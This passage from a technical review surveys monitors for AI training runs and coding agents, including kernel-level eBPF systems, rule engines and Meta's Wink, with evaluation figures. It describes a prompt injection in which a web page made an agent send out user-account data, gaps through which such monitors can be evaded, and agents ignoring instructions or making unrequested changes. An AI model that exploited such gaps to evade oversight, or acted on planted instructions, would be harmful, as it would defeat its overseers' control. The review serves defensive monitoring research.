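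Nobody seems to have measured directly how many of LLMZero's stopped runs would have beaten the best recipe. An experiment could measure this by ignoring a random sample of STOP verdicts and letting those runs finish.

Fang and colleagues repeated the search on the music-theory task without early stopping and got a test accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 82.2% for the full system. On a test of 500 questions, the difference is three answers. Without early stopping, the search used computing 0.29 times as efficiently. Early stopping therefore saved a lot of computing on this task without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But this is indirect evidence about whether early stopping discards good runs, because there was one search of each kind and stopping a run changes which runs the system tries next. The two searches could have reached similar scores even if early stopping ended a run that might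 have turned out best.

The validation score can also mislead an early-stopping method. On a set of science questions, one phase of training made the model's choices much less varied. Its validation score rose slightly while its score on the separate test questions fell. A method that used only the validation score would probably have let the run continue.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* offers a better test of stopping decisions, because the researchers replayed runs that had already finished. They used 85 runs from ten pretraining sweeps, each of which trained language models from scratch with different settings. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the first 20% of each run and forecast the rest. The researchers then kept only the run with the best forecast in each sweep. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the lowest in its sweep was at most 1% of the sweep's range of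 final losses.

If m of n runs continue after the first 20%, the computing used is 0.2 + 0.8m/n of the amount needed to finish every run. Keeping one run out of eight therefore uses 30% of that amount. Over the whole replay, the forecasts saved about two thirds of it.

The result does not carry over easily to LLMZero. On sweeps that used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the forecasts were no better than keeping the runs that were ahead at the time. Rewards in reinforcement learning are noisy, so the beginning of the curve predicts the end less reliably.

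Even a smooth curve can't show the effect of a later change. The researchers trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. In 36 pairs that differed in this change, the run that was ahead at the 20% mark finished ahead only 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which received a description of the change, picked the winner in all 36. A stopper that only compares curves would do no better than chance in such cases, so it is worth giving it the configuration and code too.

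### Predicting failures before they happen

Broken runs are harder to recognise in advance. The lead times quoted earlier from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* come from a failure test, which drew on 358 runs whose logs showed one of four problems:

- a blow-up in KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself
- a collapse in the reward
- a jump in the loss from which the run did not recover
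- invalid or infinite numbers

Of these runs, 171 failed after at least 14% of their planned budget and had enough data around that point. The researchers drew 100 of them, balanced by type of failure and stage of training, and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source.

In the main test, each monitor checked a run at up to four points between 10% and 90% of the budget. Each check used the whole log up to that point, and failing runs were checked only before they failed. The researchers used runs from other sources to set the thresholds, which allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. The table gives times and amounts of computing as percentages of a run's budget.

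| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead time | Saved per failed run | Lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in loss | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Boosted trees | 41% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |

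The gradient norm measures the strength of the signal that training uses to update the model. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, here using statistics of the curves. They did best, but no monitor in the table caught half the failures. A simple threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but it is left out of the table because KL divergence was also used to define many of the failures.

The trees may have achieved their long lead time by picking out runs that looked risky from the start, rather than by detecting faults as they developed. They raised false alarms on 20.5% of healthy runs, which wasted an average of 17% of the budget across all healthy runs. The average false alarm therefore left 83% of the run unfinished, so the alarms must mostly have come at the earliest checks.

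The language models received the run's configuration, description and code as well as the log, but they caught fewer failures than the trees and usually warned late. In a second test, each monitor saw a stretch of log covering 10% of the budget and estimated the probability of failure. The AUROC score is the chance that a monitor rates a random failing run as riskier than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the log ended 2% of the budget before the failure, the three language models in the table scored 0.73 or 0.74 and the trees 0.72. When it ended 10% of the budget before, the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67 and the trees 0.65.

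The most recent measurements helped most. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.73 to 0.74 with the latest 10% of the log, but only 0.53 to 0.56 with the first 10% or with the configuration alone. Among 90 alarms examined, the models cited the configuration as a reason for 77% of false alarms and 50% of correct early alarms. They cited the shape of the curve and the gradient norm more often for correct early alarms than for false ones. Unusual settings seem to make language models raise alarms on healthy runs. The configuration may therefore help a monitor choose between two healthy runs but mislead it about whether a run will break.

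Adding a language model's probability to the numerical measurements improved the AUROC by less than 0.02, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that data missing from ordinary logs, such as the training examples, the model's outputs and the detailed gradients, may provide better warnings.

### ByteRobust's fixed triggers and code rollback

ByteRobust, which manages large training jobs at ByteDance, mainly reacts to faults after they happen. It uses fixed triggers, such as invalid numbers or a fivefold jump in the loss. Human engineers write the training code, but ByteRobust, much like a monitor for an agent, has to detect a fault, stop the job and repair it.

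Many faults at this scale are easy to detect. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Errors from the GPU software were the most common, at 36% of incidents. A fault that produces a clear error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to its source. Jobs that hang, about 10% of incidents, are harder to detect because they may log nothing until they time out 30 or 60 minutes later. Invalid numbers were rare, at 0.3%, but their cause can be very hard to find. In one case, the cause was GPUs that occasionally computed wrong values, and engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to identify them.

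The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses came from users' code and 21 from the hardware or other infrastructure. Three of the four cases of invalid numbers came from infrastructure. A repair that always changed the code would have been wrong in those three cases.

ByteRobust therefore replaces a group of suspect machines with spare ones without waiting for a full diagnosis, even if some of the machines it removes are healthy. When a recent code change may be responsible, it can return to an earlier version of the code to test this and get the job running again. This differs from LLMZero's rollback, which restores an earlier model and changes the settings.

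An unnecessary stop loses little training progress in ByteRobust because the system can save a checkpoint at every training step with less than 0.9% overhead. In a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the elapsed time went into productive training. This figure reflects the whole system, including the spare machines and fast restarts, not just the triggers.

### How much computing a monitor saves

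The net saving per run is

N = p·S − (1 − p)·H − C,

where p is the share of runs that fail, S the computing saved per failed run, H the healthy work lost per healthy run and C the cost of monitoring. All amounts are fractions of one run's full budget.

For the boosted trees in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, S is 0.20 and H is 0.17. LLMZero provides a rough upper estimate for C. Its language-model calls cost $48 over four tasks that used at least 16,600 GPU-hours, or less than 0.3 cents per GPU-hour. If a GPU-hour costs one dollar, C is about 0.003. Trees would cost even less. For small training runs, though, a language model could use a larger share of the budget, because a check costs about the same whether the run uses one GPU or sixty-four.

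In the study's 300 runs, the trees saved 100 × 0.20 = 20 full runs' worth of computing. False stops wasted 200 × 0.17 = 34, and monitoring would use another 300 × 0.003 = 0.9, for a net loss of about 15 full runs. With these figures, the trees would break even only if about 47% of runs failed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which saved less per failure, would need a failure rate of about 70%. Real failure rates are probably much lower, so false stops would waste even more computing.

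S is conservative in one respect, because it counts only the computing between the alarm and the failure. An agent that does not notice a failure may let the broken run continue to the end. A fixed check for invalid numbers would prevent much of that additional waste without predicting anything.

The result also depends heavily on what happens after a false stop. H counts the unfinished part of a healthy run as lost, which is reasonable if nobody returns to it. If the agent restarts the run from the beginning and completes it, only the work done before the alarm is lost. That loss is 0.205 − 0.17 = 0.035 of the budget per healthy run, or 7 full runs in total. The monitor then saves about 12 full runs, or about 19 if the agent resumes from a recent checkpoint.

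These better outcomes assume that the agent can tell which stops were mistaken. If it resumes every stopped run, the failing runs continue too, and the saving is lost. A compromise would be to pause a suspicious run, save a checkpoint and give the GPUs to another run while the agent or a person examines the log.

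## Rule-based monitors: kernel events, ordering rules and data checks

A training log contains only what the program prints. An agent's code can also start other programs, change files and send data over a network. These actions pass through the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a monitor there can detect them even if the agent's software does not report them. Other monitors check an action before the agent takes it, or check the data it produces. Most of these monitors use fixed rules instead of forecasts, so their success depends largely on whether someone has written the right rule.

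### Watching an agent from the kernel

eBPF is a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel itself. Before loading such a program, the kernel checks that it uses memory safely and is certain to finish. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an eBPF monitor that collects two streams of events. The first contains the messages between the agent and its language model, which indicate what the agent intends. These messages are normally encrypted in transit, so the monitor reads them at the library functions that encrypt and decrypt them. The second contains system events that show what the agent's code does, such as starting processes, opening files and making network connections.

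To match the two streams, AgentSight records which process started which, so it can trace a command back to the agent even if a script launched it. It also links system events to a model response that preceded them within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands from the response reappear in the events. A second language model then reads the matched record and assesses whether the actions fit the agent's task. Timing is a weak clue for long-running code, because most events in an hour-long simulation happen well after the response that started it.

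In one test, an agent had to download and build a C program. The program's README directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, which led it to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the attack because the actions did not fit the task. But the record already included the transfer, so the warning came too late to prevent it. In another test, the second model detected that an agent was stuck repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments.

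AgentSight sends nothing back to the agent, so it does not trigger repair. The software's release page, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, also describes a tool that observes agents. AgentSight slowed Anthropic's Claude Code only slightly, by an average of 2.9% (3.4% when it explored a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled the repository). However, Zheng and colleagues ran each task just three times with the monitor and three times without it, and the smallest difference was a third of a second in a 92-second task. Their case studies do not give rates of false alarms or missed failures.

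Some faults don't show up in kernel events. The displacement of the diverging spring is a number in the program's memory, and it grows without the program opening a new file, starting a process or making a connection. A kernel monitor would miss it unless the program wrote the value out and the monitor read it.

### Hooks that can block

Whether a kernel monitor can interrupt an operation depends on its hook, the point in the kernel where its eBPF program runs. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run before a sensitive operation completes, and the kernel refuses the operation if the program returns an error. Tracepoints are fixed reporting points that run after an event has occurred, so they can only observe it. Kprobes can be attached to any kernel routine, but they also only observe.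 AgentSight gets its system events from tracepoints and kprobes, so it could not block an operation even if its second model were fast enough.

Galletta's system, BPFence, checks whether the available hooks can enforce a rule before accepting it. One example rule is meant to stop an attacker from using one machine to break into another. It kills a process that reads a private login key, connects to another machine through the remote-login service SSH and then starts a new program, although each step can be innocent on its own. BPFence can enforce this rule because an LSM hook reports the last step before it takes effect. If only a tracepoint reported that step, BPFence would reject the rule.

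Rules with deadlines can only raise an alert. Suppose a program must close every file within five seconds of opening it. When the time runs out, the monitor has no pending operation to block.

ActPlane, a later system from the AgentSight team, has a wider choice of responses (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ActPlane*). A "block" rule refuses an operation in advance, a "kill" rule ends the process just after the operation, and a "notify" rule only sends the agent a message. A kill rule can still prevent some actions. When an agent uses Git to commit (permanently record) its changes, the kernel first reports that Git has started, and killing Git at that moment will probably prevent the commit. But killing a process after it has deleted a file does not bring the file back.

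One of ActPlane's rules kills Git commits unless the project's tests have passed since the agent last changed the code. The rule also applies to commits run from inside a script, which a monitor that reads only the agent's commands might miss. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and at most 8.4% to the much heavier job of compiling the Linux kernel.

### What an agent does after a block

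When an operating system blocks an operation, it usually returns only a short error code, so an agent can't learn from it what to do differently. ActPlane adds the reason, for example that the agent must run the tests before committing. To measure the effect, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and created five recorded runs for each, three that broke the rule and two that followed it. An agent continued each run for up to five steps, and an LLM judge decided whether the agent ended up complying.

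| Outcome | Without the reason | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, of 114 | 86 | 88 |
| Detected violations after which the agent complied | 27 | 86 |
| Compliant runs wrongly disrupted, of 76 | 1 | 18 |

The version without reasons is roughly a resampling control, because the agent could try again but received no advice. By this comparison, giving reasons raised compliance after a detection from 31% to 98%. It also made false alarms far more harmful. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 disruptions to overly broad rules, but they do not explain why only one disruption occurred without the reasons.

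The "notify" rules may be part of the answer. They made up 66% of the clauses in the larger set that the 38 rules came from, and a notification without its text has little effect, good or bad. If so, the experiment partly compares sending a message with sending none, and is weaker evidence of how much explaining a block helps.

Despite its false alarms, ActPlane did better than monitors that had access only to the agent's tool requests. One such monitor, which used pattern matching, corrected 38 of the 114 violations and disrupted 28 of the 76 compliant runs. There is also some evidence that ActPlane helps agents complete their tasks, since the score for implementation and testing on 21 programming tasks was 9.7 points higher with ActPlane than with no enforcement.

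### Rules about single actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) checks actions in the software that runs the agent's loop, rather than in the kernel. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and one or more responses. One example rule triggers when the agent tries to run Python code. If the code contacts a website outside an approved list and then outputs what it receives, the system asks the user to inspect the code.

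The choice of response determines whether a repair can follow:

- "Stop" ends the run, so the agent has no chance to try something else.
- "User inspection" makes the agent wait for a person. Approval lets the action proceed, and refusal ends the run.
- "Invoke action" carries out an action that the rule's author specified in advance, which may itself be a repair.
- "Self-examination" tells the model that it has violated a rule and asks it to plan a corrective action.

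The researchers tested AgentSpec with a coding agent based on CodeAct, using 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run code in 422 cases. Hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%), although the paper's summary gives a figure of over 90%. In two categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the fault it had been asked to include. Excluding those categories raises the share to 333 of 364 (91%), which may explain the higher figure. Coverage of the remaining categories was still uneven, with the rules flagging only 3 of 25 programs that had a side-channel weakness, which leaks information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run.

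The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless, so about 17% of the warnings were false alarms. The rate in ordinary programming could be quite different, since every request in the test was meant to be risky. The results count only what the system flagged and allowed, so they do not show whether the agent could have done a task more safely.

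A separate test with household robots did include safe tasks. With the rules in place, the robots carried out none of the hazardous instructions and completed 54.3% of the safe tasks, down from 58.6% without them.

Simple rules hardly slow an agent down. Checking the conditions for code took 2.83 milliseconds on average, compared with 25.4 seconds for a whole run. The delay becomes noticeable only when a rule's response involves a person or a language model.

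### Rules about the order of events

Some actions are safe only if others have come first. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, uses the example of an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before it makes a risky change to fix a system ("remediation"), it needs recent approval and a recent checkpoint. It must also keep secrets out of its reports. At every step, the monitor checks the rule

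(remediate ⇒ O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint) ∧ (report ⇒ ¬secret),

where O≤6 means "at some point in the last six steps".

Each attempt to use a tool counts as one step, and each successful completion counts as another. If the agent gets approval, collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint and then attempts the change, the attempt comes five steps after the approval and the monitor allows it. If it collects diagnostics twice, the attempt comes seven steps after the approval and the monitor blocks it. The monitor counts only the events it receives, so filtering out the diagnostics would make an old approval look recent.

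The monitor also has to allow for repair. If it treated one violation as permanent, it would keep blocking the agent even after the agent obtained approval. Ferrando's monitor checks only whether the current request is allowed, given what has happened so far. A blocked tool does not run, but the agent can make a corrected request later.

Ferrando tested this monitor alongside a second one that checked the destination and text of each report. The tests used seven scripted workflows with 34 tool requests, six of which were unsafe.

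| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out, of 6 | Safe requests blocked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Order monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The order monitor missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret report wrongly labelled as safe. The report monitor missed one change without approval and one with an outdated approval. Another test used the rule that approval for one incident does not authorise a report about a different one. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers from the order monitor's events, one of six unsafe reports got through. When the monitor received no approval events, it blocked both legitimate reports. The rule was the same each time, so these errors came entirely from missing evidence.

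These tests show that the monitors can work together, but not how they would perform with a real agent. The corrected requests were scripted, and a language model might not have made them. Ferrando also ran four demonstrations with a small language model, one safe and three that each led to a block. Ferrando calls them "single witnesses" and says they do not show how often models choose unsafe actions or how well the monitor would handle realistic incidents.

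*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a system called Agent-C. If the model generates an action that breaks an ordering rule, Agent-C goes back and samples one that complies, so the agent does not have to interpret an error message. On customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task success also rose by about three points for each model.

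### Checks on the data

An agent can follow every rule about its actions and still produce a bad table. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) presents ADP-MA, a group of agents that write and run data-processing code. After each piece of code finishes, a monitor compares the result with fixed thresholds and decides whether the system should continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. The monitor does not call a language model. Its main thresholds are as follows.

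| Check | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Growth in rows | 500% | none |
| Rise in share of missing values | 20 points | none |
| Running time of one agent | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Share of budget spent | 80% | 100% |

In one task, the agents had to combine three files of hourly measurements and average an index of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. The files had no column names, so the loading command treated the first row of data as the names, and the agents' code then joined the tables incorrectly. A join pairs each row in one table with every row in the other that has the same value in a chosen column. If a value appears 20 times in one table and 30 times in the other, the result has 600 rows for that value. The agents' join produced a valid table with 260 times as many rows as it should have had, and Python raised no error.

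ADP-MA tries new code on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on the full dataset. In the 100-row trial, the monitor detected the extra rows and a 45-point rise in missing values. The code had already finished, so the monitor could not interrupt it, but the fault never reached the full dataset. An error analyser identified a faulty merge and supplied a hint about astronomy files. The planning agent then revised that step to handle files without column names, and the next attempt succeeded.

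This is one successful case, and Khurana does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms. The thresholds come from 30 development tasks and may not suit other tasks. For example, a correct program that turns 8,760 hourly readings into 12 monthly averages removes more than 99% of the rows, so it would cross the critical threshold unless the monitor also considered the purpose of the step.

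The ablations do not isolate the monitor's effect either, because Khurana removed other parts of the system but never the monitor. One ablation does suggest that intervening can make agents less successful. Switching off a language model that criticised plans raised the success rate on 100 database queries from 61% to 68%, because the criticism had led the agents to complicate plans that were already adequate.

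### Faults without a rule

Khurana's review of 105 scientific data tasks found a fault that the monitor's thresholds did not cover. Scientific files often mark a missing measurement with a placeholder such as 9999.99. If 99 readings average 3 and the hundredth is this placeholder, the average becomes about 103. The table has the right number of rows and no empty cells, so it triggers none of the thresholds. Placeholders caused 18 failures before Khurana added a cleaning step to the code template. Either a limit on plausible values or an exact check of the answer could have caught them, but someone would have had to supply it beforehand.

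Language models can also write rules, but theirs have similar gaps. AgentSpec gave OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the risky code cases as examples, and the rules o1 wrote caught 87% of the rest. Some rules protected only the system files named in the examples and missed others in the same folder. Other rules were too broad. For example, a rule meant to prevent robots from pouring liquids unsafely banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

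Even a suitable rule fails if the fault occurs somewhere the monitor does not cover. In a test of ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, an agent without the monitor behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28. The missed cases involved harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, and changes within online services that its kernel hooks could not detect. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

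An attacker can also evade a rule that looks for Git by using a different program that does the same job. BPFence's SSH rule follows each process separately, so an attacker could divide the three steps among several processes. Galletta explicitly assumes that attackers do not try this. A coding agent might split the steps this way without intending to evade the monitor, because agents routinely run each command in a new process.

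## Wink: guidance sent to coding agents at Meta without stopping them

A fixed rule can count repeated commands or missing values, but it can't easily detect when an agent has stopped doing what its user asked. Meta's Wink uses a language model to check for this by reading the agent's history at regular intervals. If the model finds a fault, Wink sends the agent a written reminder, but it never delays or cancels an action. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) tested Wink on the everyday work of Meta's engineers, whereas most of the systems described so far ran only on benchmarks.

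### From a check to a reminder

The agent works inside Visual Studio Code, a program for editing code, where it explains, writes and reviews code. To decide which faults Wink should look for, Nanda and colleagues studied hundreds of runs that engineers had marked with a "Dislike" button. They settled on three types:

- Specification drift, in which the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested.
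- Reasoning problems, which in practice means loops. Typical signs are three or more similar tool calls in a row, or repeated edits to one file without progress.
- Tool call failures, in which the agent keeps calling a tool with wrong arguments, or calls a tool that does not exist, and does not change its approach.

A check then goes through these steps:

1. After every k steps, the agent's software sends the history so far to an observer, which is a language model with its own prompt. The agent carries on working. In one experiment, k was 5.
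2. The observer decides whether the history contains a fault and, if so, of which type.
3. For a fault, it also writes guidance, a short list of dos and don'ts based on stored instructions for that type.
4. After each action, the agent's software looks for a finished verdict. If there is one and it reports a fault, the software adds the guidance to the conversation, inside tags that mark it as a system reminder. The engineer does not see it.
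5. The agent reads the guidance before it chooses its next action.

In one case, an engineer told the agent to review a code change with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode. Instead, the agent began collecting the changes and reading the code itself. The observer classified this as specification drift, and the guidance named the right tool and setting. The agent then ran the tool and completed the review.

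Nanda and colleagues write the agent's next input as

AgentInput_{k+1} = Trajectory_k + Guidance(k),

where Trajectory_k is the history up to step k. This is exact only if the observer answers before the agent takes another step. If the agent takes d more steps in the meantime, it reads the guidance just before step k + d + 1, and the guidance does not take the last d steps into account. A fault that begins just after one check must also wait for the next, so the detection delay can reach k + d steps. With k = 5 and d = 2, that is seven steps. Meta has not published typical values of d.

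### Why Meta chose not to block the agent

Engineers expect the agent to respond quickly, but a blocking observer would make every run, even a healthy one, wait for a model call every k steps. These waits can be noticeable. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that sometimes calls a language model for advice. The advice took 5.8 to 39.5 seconds on average, depending on the models and tasks.

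Because the agent keeps working while Wink prepares guidance, some guidance arrives too late. Nanda and colleagues found cases in which it was redundant because the agent had already recovered, but they do not say how common these were. If the agent has already edited the wrong file, the guidance can only lead it to undo the edit.

Long intervals between checks can have the same effect even without a slow observer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an adviser checked a coding agent every five steps. At step 10, the agent opened the file containing the bug, but the adviser wrongly concluded that the agent had not found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The adviser recommended a fix only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to submit its work.

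Unlike Wink, another system for coding agents, SICA, has an asynchronous overseer that can stop the agent as well as notify it, according to *PAUSE* (2026). Some evidence suggests that advice alone is less effective than advice combined with blocking. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a blocking monitor that reads the agent's proposed action before it runs. If the run is going reasonably well, the monitor lets the action through and adds advice. If the agent is stuck or the action would make things worse, the system discards the action and the agent has to propose another.

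Cadence first inspects the agent after five steps. It lengthens the interval by two steps after each piece of advice, up to 20, and resets it to five after discarding an action. On 300 software-repair tasks, an agent with Cadence solved 42.3%. When the monitor could only advise, the agent solved 35.0%, or 22 fewer tasks. The agent waited for about six inspections per task. That delay may be acceptable in a benchmark but less so when an engineer is watching.

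### How common the faults are

Before switching on the guidance, Nanda and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 42,900 runs sampled from five weeks of normal use. A run could have more than one type of fault.

| Fault | Runs flagged | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 6,827 | 16.0% |
| Unrequested changes | 2,833 | 6.6% |
| Loops | 2,232 | 5.2% |
| Tool call failures | 6,001 | 14.0% |
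| Any of these | 12,499 | 29.2% |

Because Wink acts on the classifiers' output, the researchers required at least 80% of their flags to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4, given examples from engineers' complaints, did best across the categories.

This requirement still permits many false alarms. The four classifiers raised 17,893 flags, so at exactly 80% precision about 3,600 would be wrong. If each wrong flag were on a different run, they would affect about 8% of all runs. Precision does not measure missed failures, and Nanda and colleagues give no figure for those. The true share of runs with a fault could therefore be higher or lower than 29%.

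The precision of the live checks may be lower, because an early check covers only the first few steps, when fewer runs have gone wrong. Suppose a classifier raises 80 correct flags and 20 false ones on a set of finished runs. If faults are half as common at an early check, it will raise about 40 correct flags and about 20 false ones, so its precision falls from 80% to 67%.

A newer or larger model does not remove all of these faults. The researchers compared two Anthropic models from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in 13.2% of runs, compared with 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Opus got into loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). Both had tool call failures in about 11% of runs. The rates for current models could be quite different.

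### Recovery according to an LLM judge

Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. An LLM judge read the steps before the intervention, the fault Wink detected, the guidance and the next 15 steps. It marked a run as recovered if the fault had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. The judge had to answer "not recovered" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Fault | One intervention | Several interventions | All runs |
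|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Specification drift | 87.8% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| All faults | 90.9% | 79.1% | 84.9% |

The last column combines the two groups and is probably the fairest summary, because Wink's success partly determines which group a run belongs to. If the first reminder fails and the agent keeps looping, a later check will probably find the loop again and send another reminder, which moves the run into the second group. The runs with one intervention are therefore disproportionately those in which the first reminder worked. The difference is largest for reasoning problems, where 71% of the runs had several interventions.

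The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers checked "tens" of its verdicts by hand and found a precision of 85.7%. If this small sample is representative, about 4,050 of the 4,723 runs marked as recovered after one intervention did recover. That is 78% of the group, although the judge may also have missed some recoveries.

False alarms can also raise the figure. If Wink warns a healthy agent that it is looping, the judge will find no loop in the next 15 steps and may well count the run as a recovery.

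Most importantly, this measure had no comparison group. An agent that calls a tool with a wrong argument often reads the error message and corrects the call by itself. The judge would count this as a recovery even if the guidance made no difference. Wink's "recovery rate" therefore includes runs that would have succeeded anyway, unlike the rate that Vasudev and colleagues measure.

### Checks with and without guidance

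A second experiment did have a comparison group. Wink ran in "shadow mode" on a random part of the live traffic, meaning the observer looked for faults but sent no guidance. It ran normally on another part. Both groups used an interval of five steps.

| | Detection only | Detection and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 711 | 759 |
| Checks | 3,864 | 4,168 |
| Checks that found a fault | 18.61% | 15.14% |

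Guidance lowered the share of checks with a fault by 3.5 percentage points, a relative drop of 19%. This is better evidence that guidance changes what agents do, because faults that agents correct by themselves occur in both groups.

Nanda and colleagues report p = 0.00003, but their test treats every check as independent. Each run contributed five to six checks on average, and an agent stuck in a loop at one check is likely to be stuck at the next. If the correlation between checks in the same run were 0.5, the effective sample would be about a third as large and the p-value would rise to roughly 0.02. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they report.

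The observer that sends the guidance also measures its effect. When guidance is on, the history the observer reads includes its own earlier reminders, which could influence its later verdicts.

### The 15-day A/B test

In the third test, the researchers split all live traffic equally between a group with Wink and a group without it. They compared the groups' ordinary usage statistics, so neither the observer nor the judge affected the measurements.

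| Measure | Relative change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent's running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The changes are small in absolute terms. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, or about two fewer failures per thousand calls. The change in running time could easily be due to chance. Still, a 5% saving in tokens is worth having in a system with thousands of users, if the observer's own calls use fewer tokens than it saves. Nanda and colleagues do not say whether the token count includes those calls.

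Engineers intervened less often to correct the agent, which is perhaps the most useful result. This is also somewhat surprising, because guidance about specification drift sometimes led the agent to end its turn and ask the engineer what to do.

### How a 90% recovery rate fits with effects near 5%

The judge evaluated only runs in which Wink intervened, while the A/B test averaged over all sessions. Most sessions probably had no fault for Wink to correct. Many of the agents that recovered would have recovered without Wink.

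For example, suppose that 29 of 100 runs develop a fault and Wink warns the agent in each one. If 26 of those agents recover, the recovery rate is about 90%. But if 20 of them would have recovered without help, Wink has changed the outcome of only 6 of the 100 runs. If those six runs would otherwise have had an average number of failed tool calls, and Wink halves that number, the total across all 100 runs falls by 3%.

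An experiment with a different system shows that agents can often recover without guidance. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, took 200 moments at which their monitor had found a fault and continued each run twice from the same state. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with guidance and in 33.5% without it. Guidance added 27 percentage points, less than half of the 60.5%. Their agent was a small model, and a stronger one might recover by itself more often.

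Neither the recovery rate nor the A/B test measures whether the agent completed its task. An agent can stop looping and still write incorrect code. It could also give up early, which would reduce its token use, running time and failed tool calls. To measure task success, Meta could have counted how often the finished code passed its tests or how often engineers kept it.

### Whether periodic guidance helps agents finish tasks

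Other researchers have tested designs similar to Wink on tasks with a definite right answer. A slow observer makes guidance arrive at unpredictable steps, so Wang and colleagues built a blocking version to avoid this. Their monitor used GPT-5.2 and gave advice at every check, whether or not it had found a fault. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software issues, with two agents that both used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

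| Agent | No monitor | Every 3 steps | Every 5 steps | Every 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 17.0% | 33.3% | 34.0% | 26.3% |
| Moatless | 24.0% | 33.0% | 30.7% | 31.0% |

These gains are large, but some of them may come from a stronger model's additional knowledge rather than from monitoring. When Wang and colleagues switched mini-swe-agent to GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% of the tasks on its own, even the full Cadence system added only 4.7 points. They attribute this partly to shorter runs, which left the monitor fewer chances to intervene. A control in which GPT-5.2 gave advice only once, at the start, would help separate these explanations.

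Liu and colleagues found smaller gains on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues. Advice every five steps raised the success rates of three agents by 2 to 13 points, but it also caused 11 to 17 previously successful runs per agent to fail. LivePlan, which asks for advice only after a fixed rule has detected a problem, did better with all three. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, 35 of the 152 tasks that an agent failed with LivePlan never triggered a rule, mostly because the agent had misunderstood the bug or written a faulty fix.

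Ji and colleagues came closest to testing Wink itself. They rebuilt it from the published description and compared it with their own system, Sentry. The rebuilt version checked the agent every five actions and sent guidance only after detecting a fault. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, served as both agent and monitor.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | With Wink | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping), average reward | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
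| AppWorld (everyday apps), tests passed | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (50 issues), issues solved | 20% | 18% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (recorded websites), steps completed | 42% | 37% | 74% |

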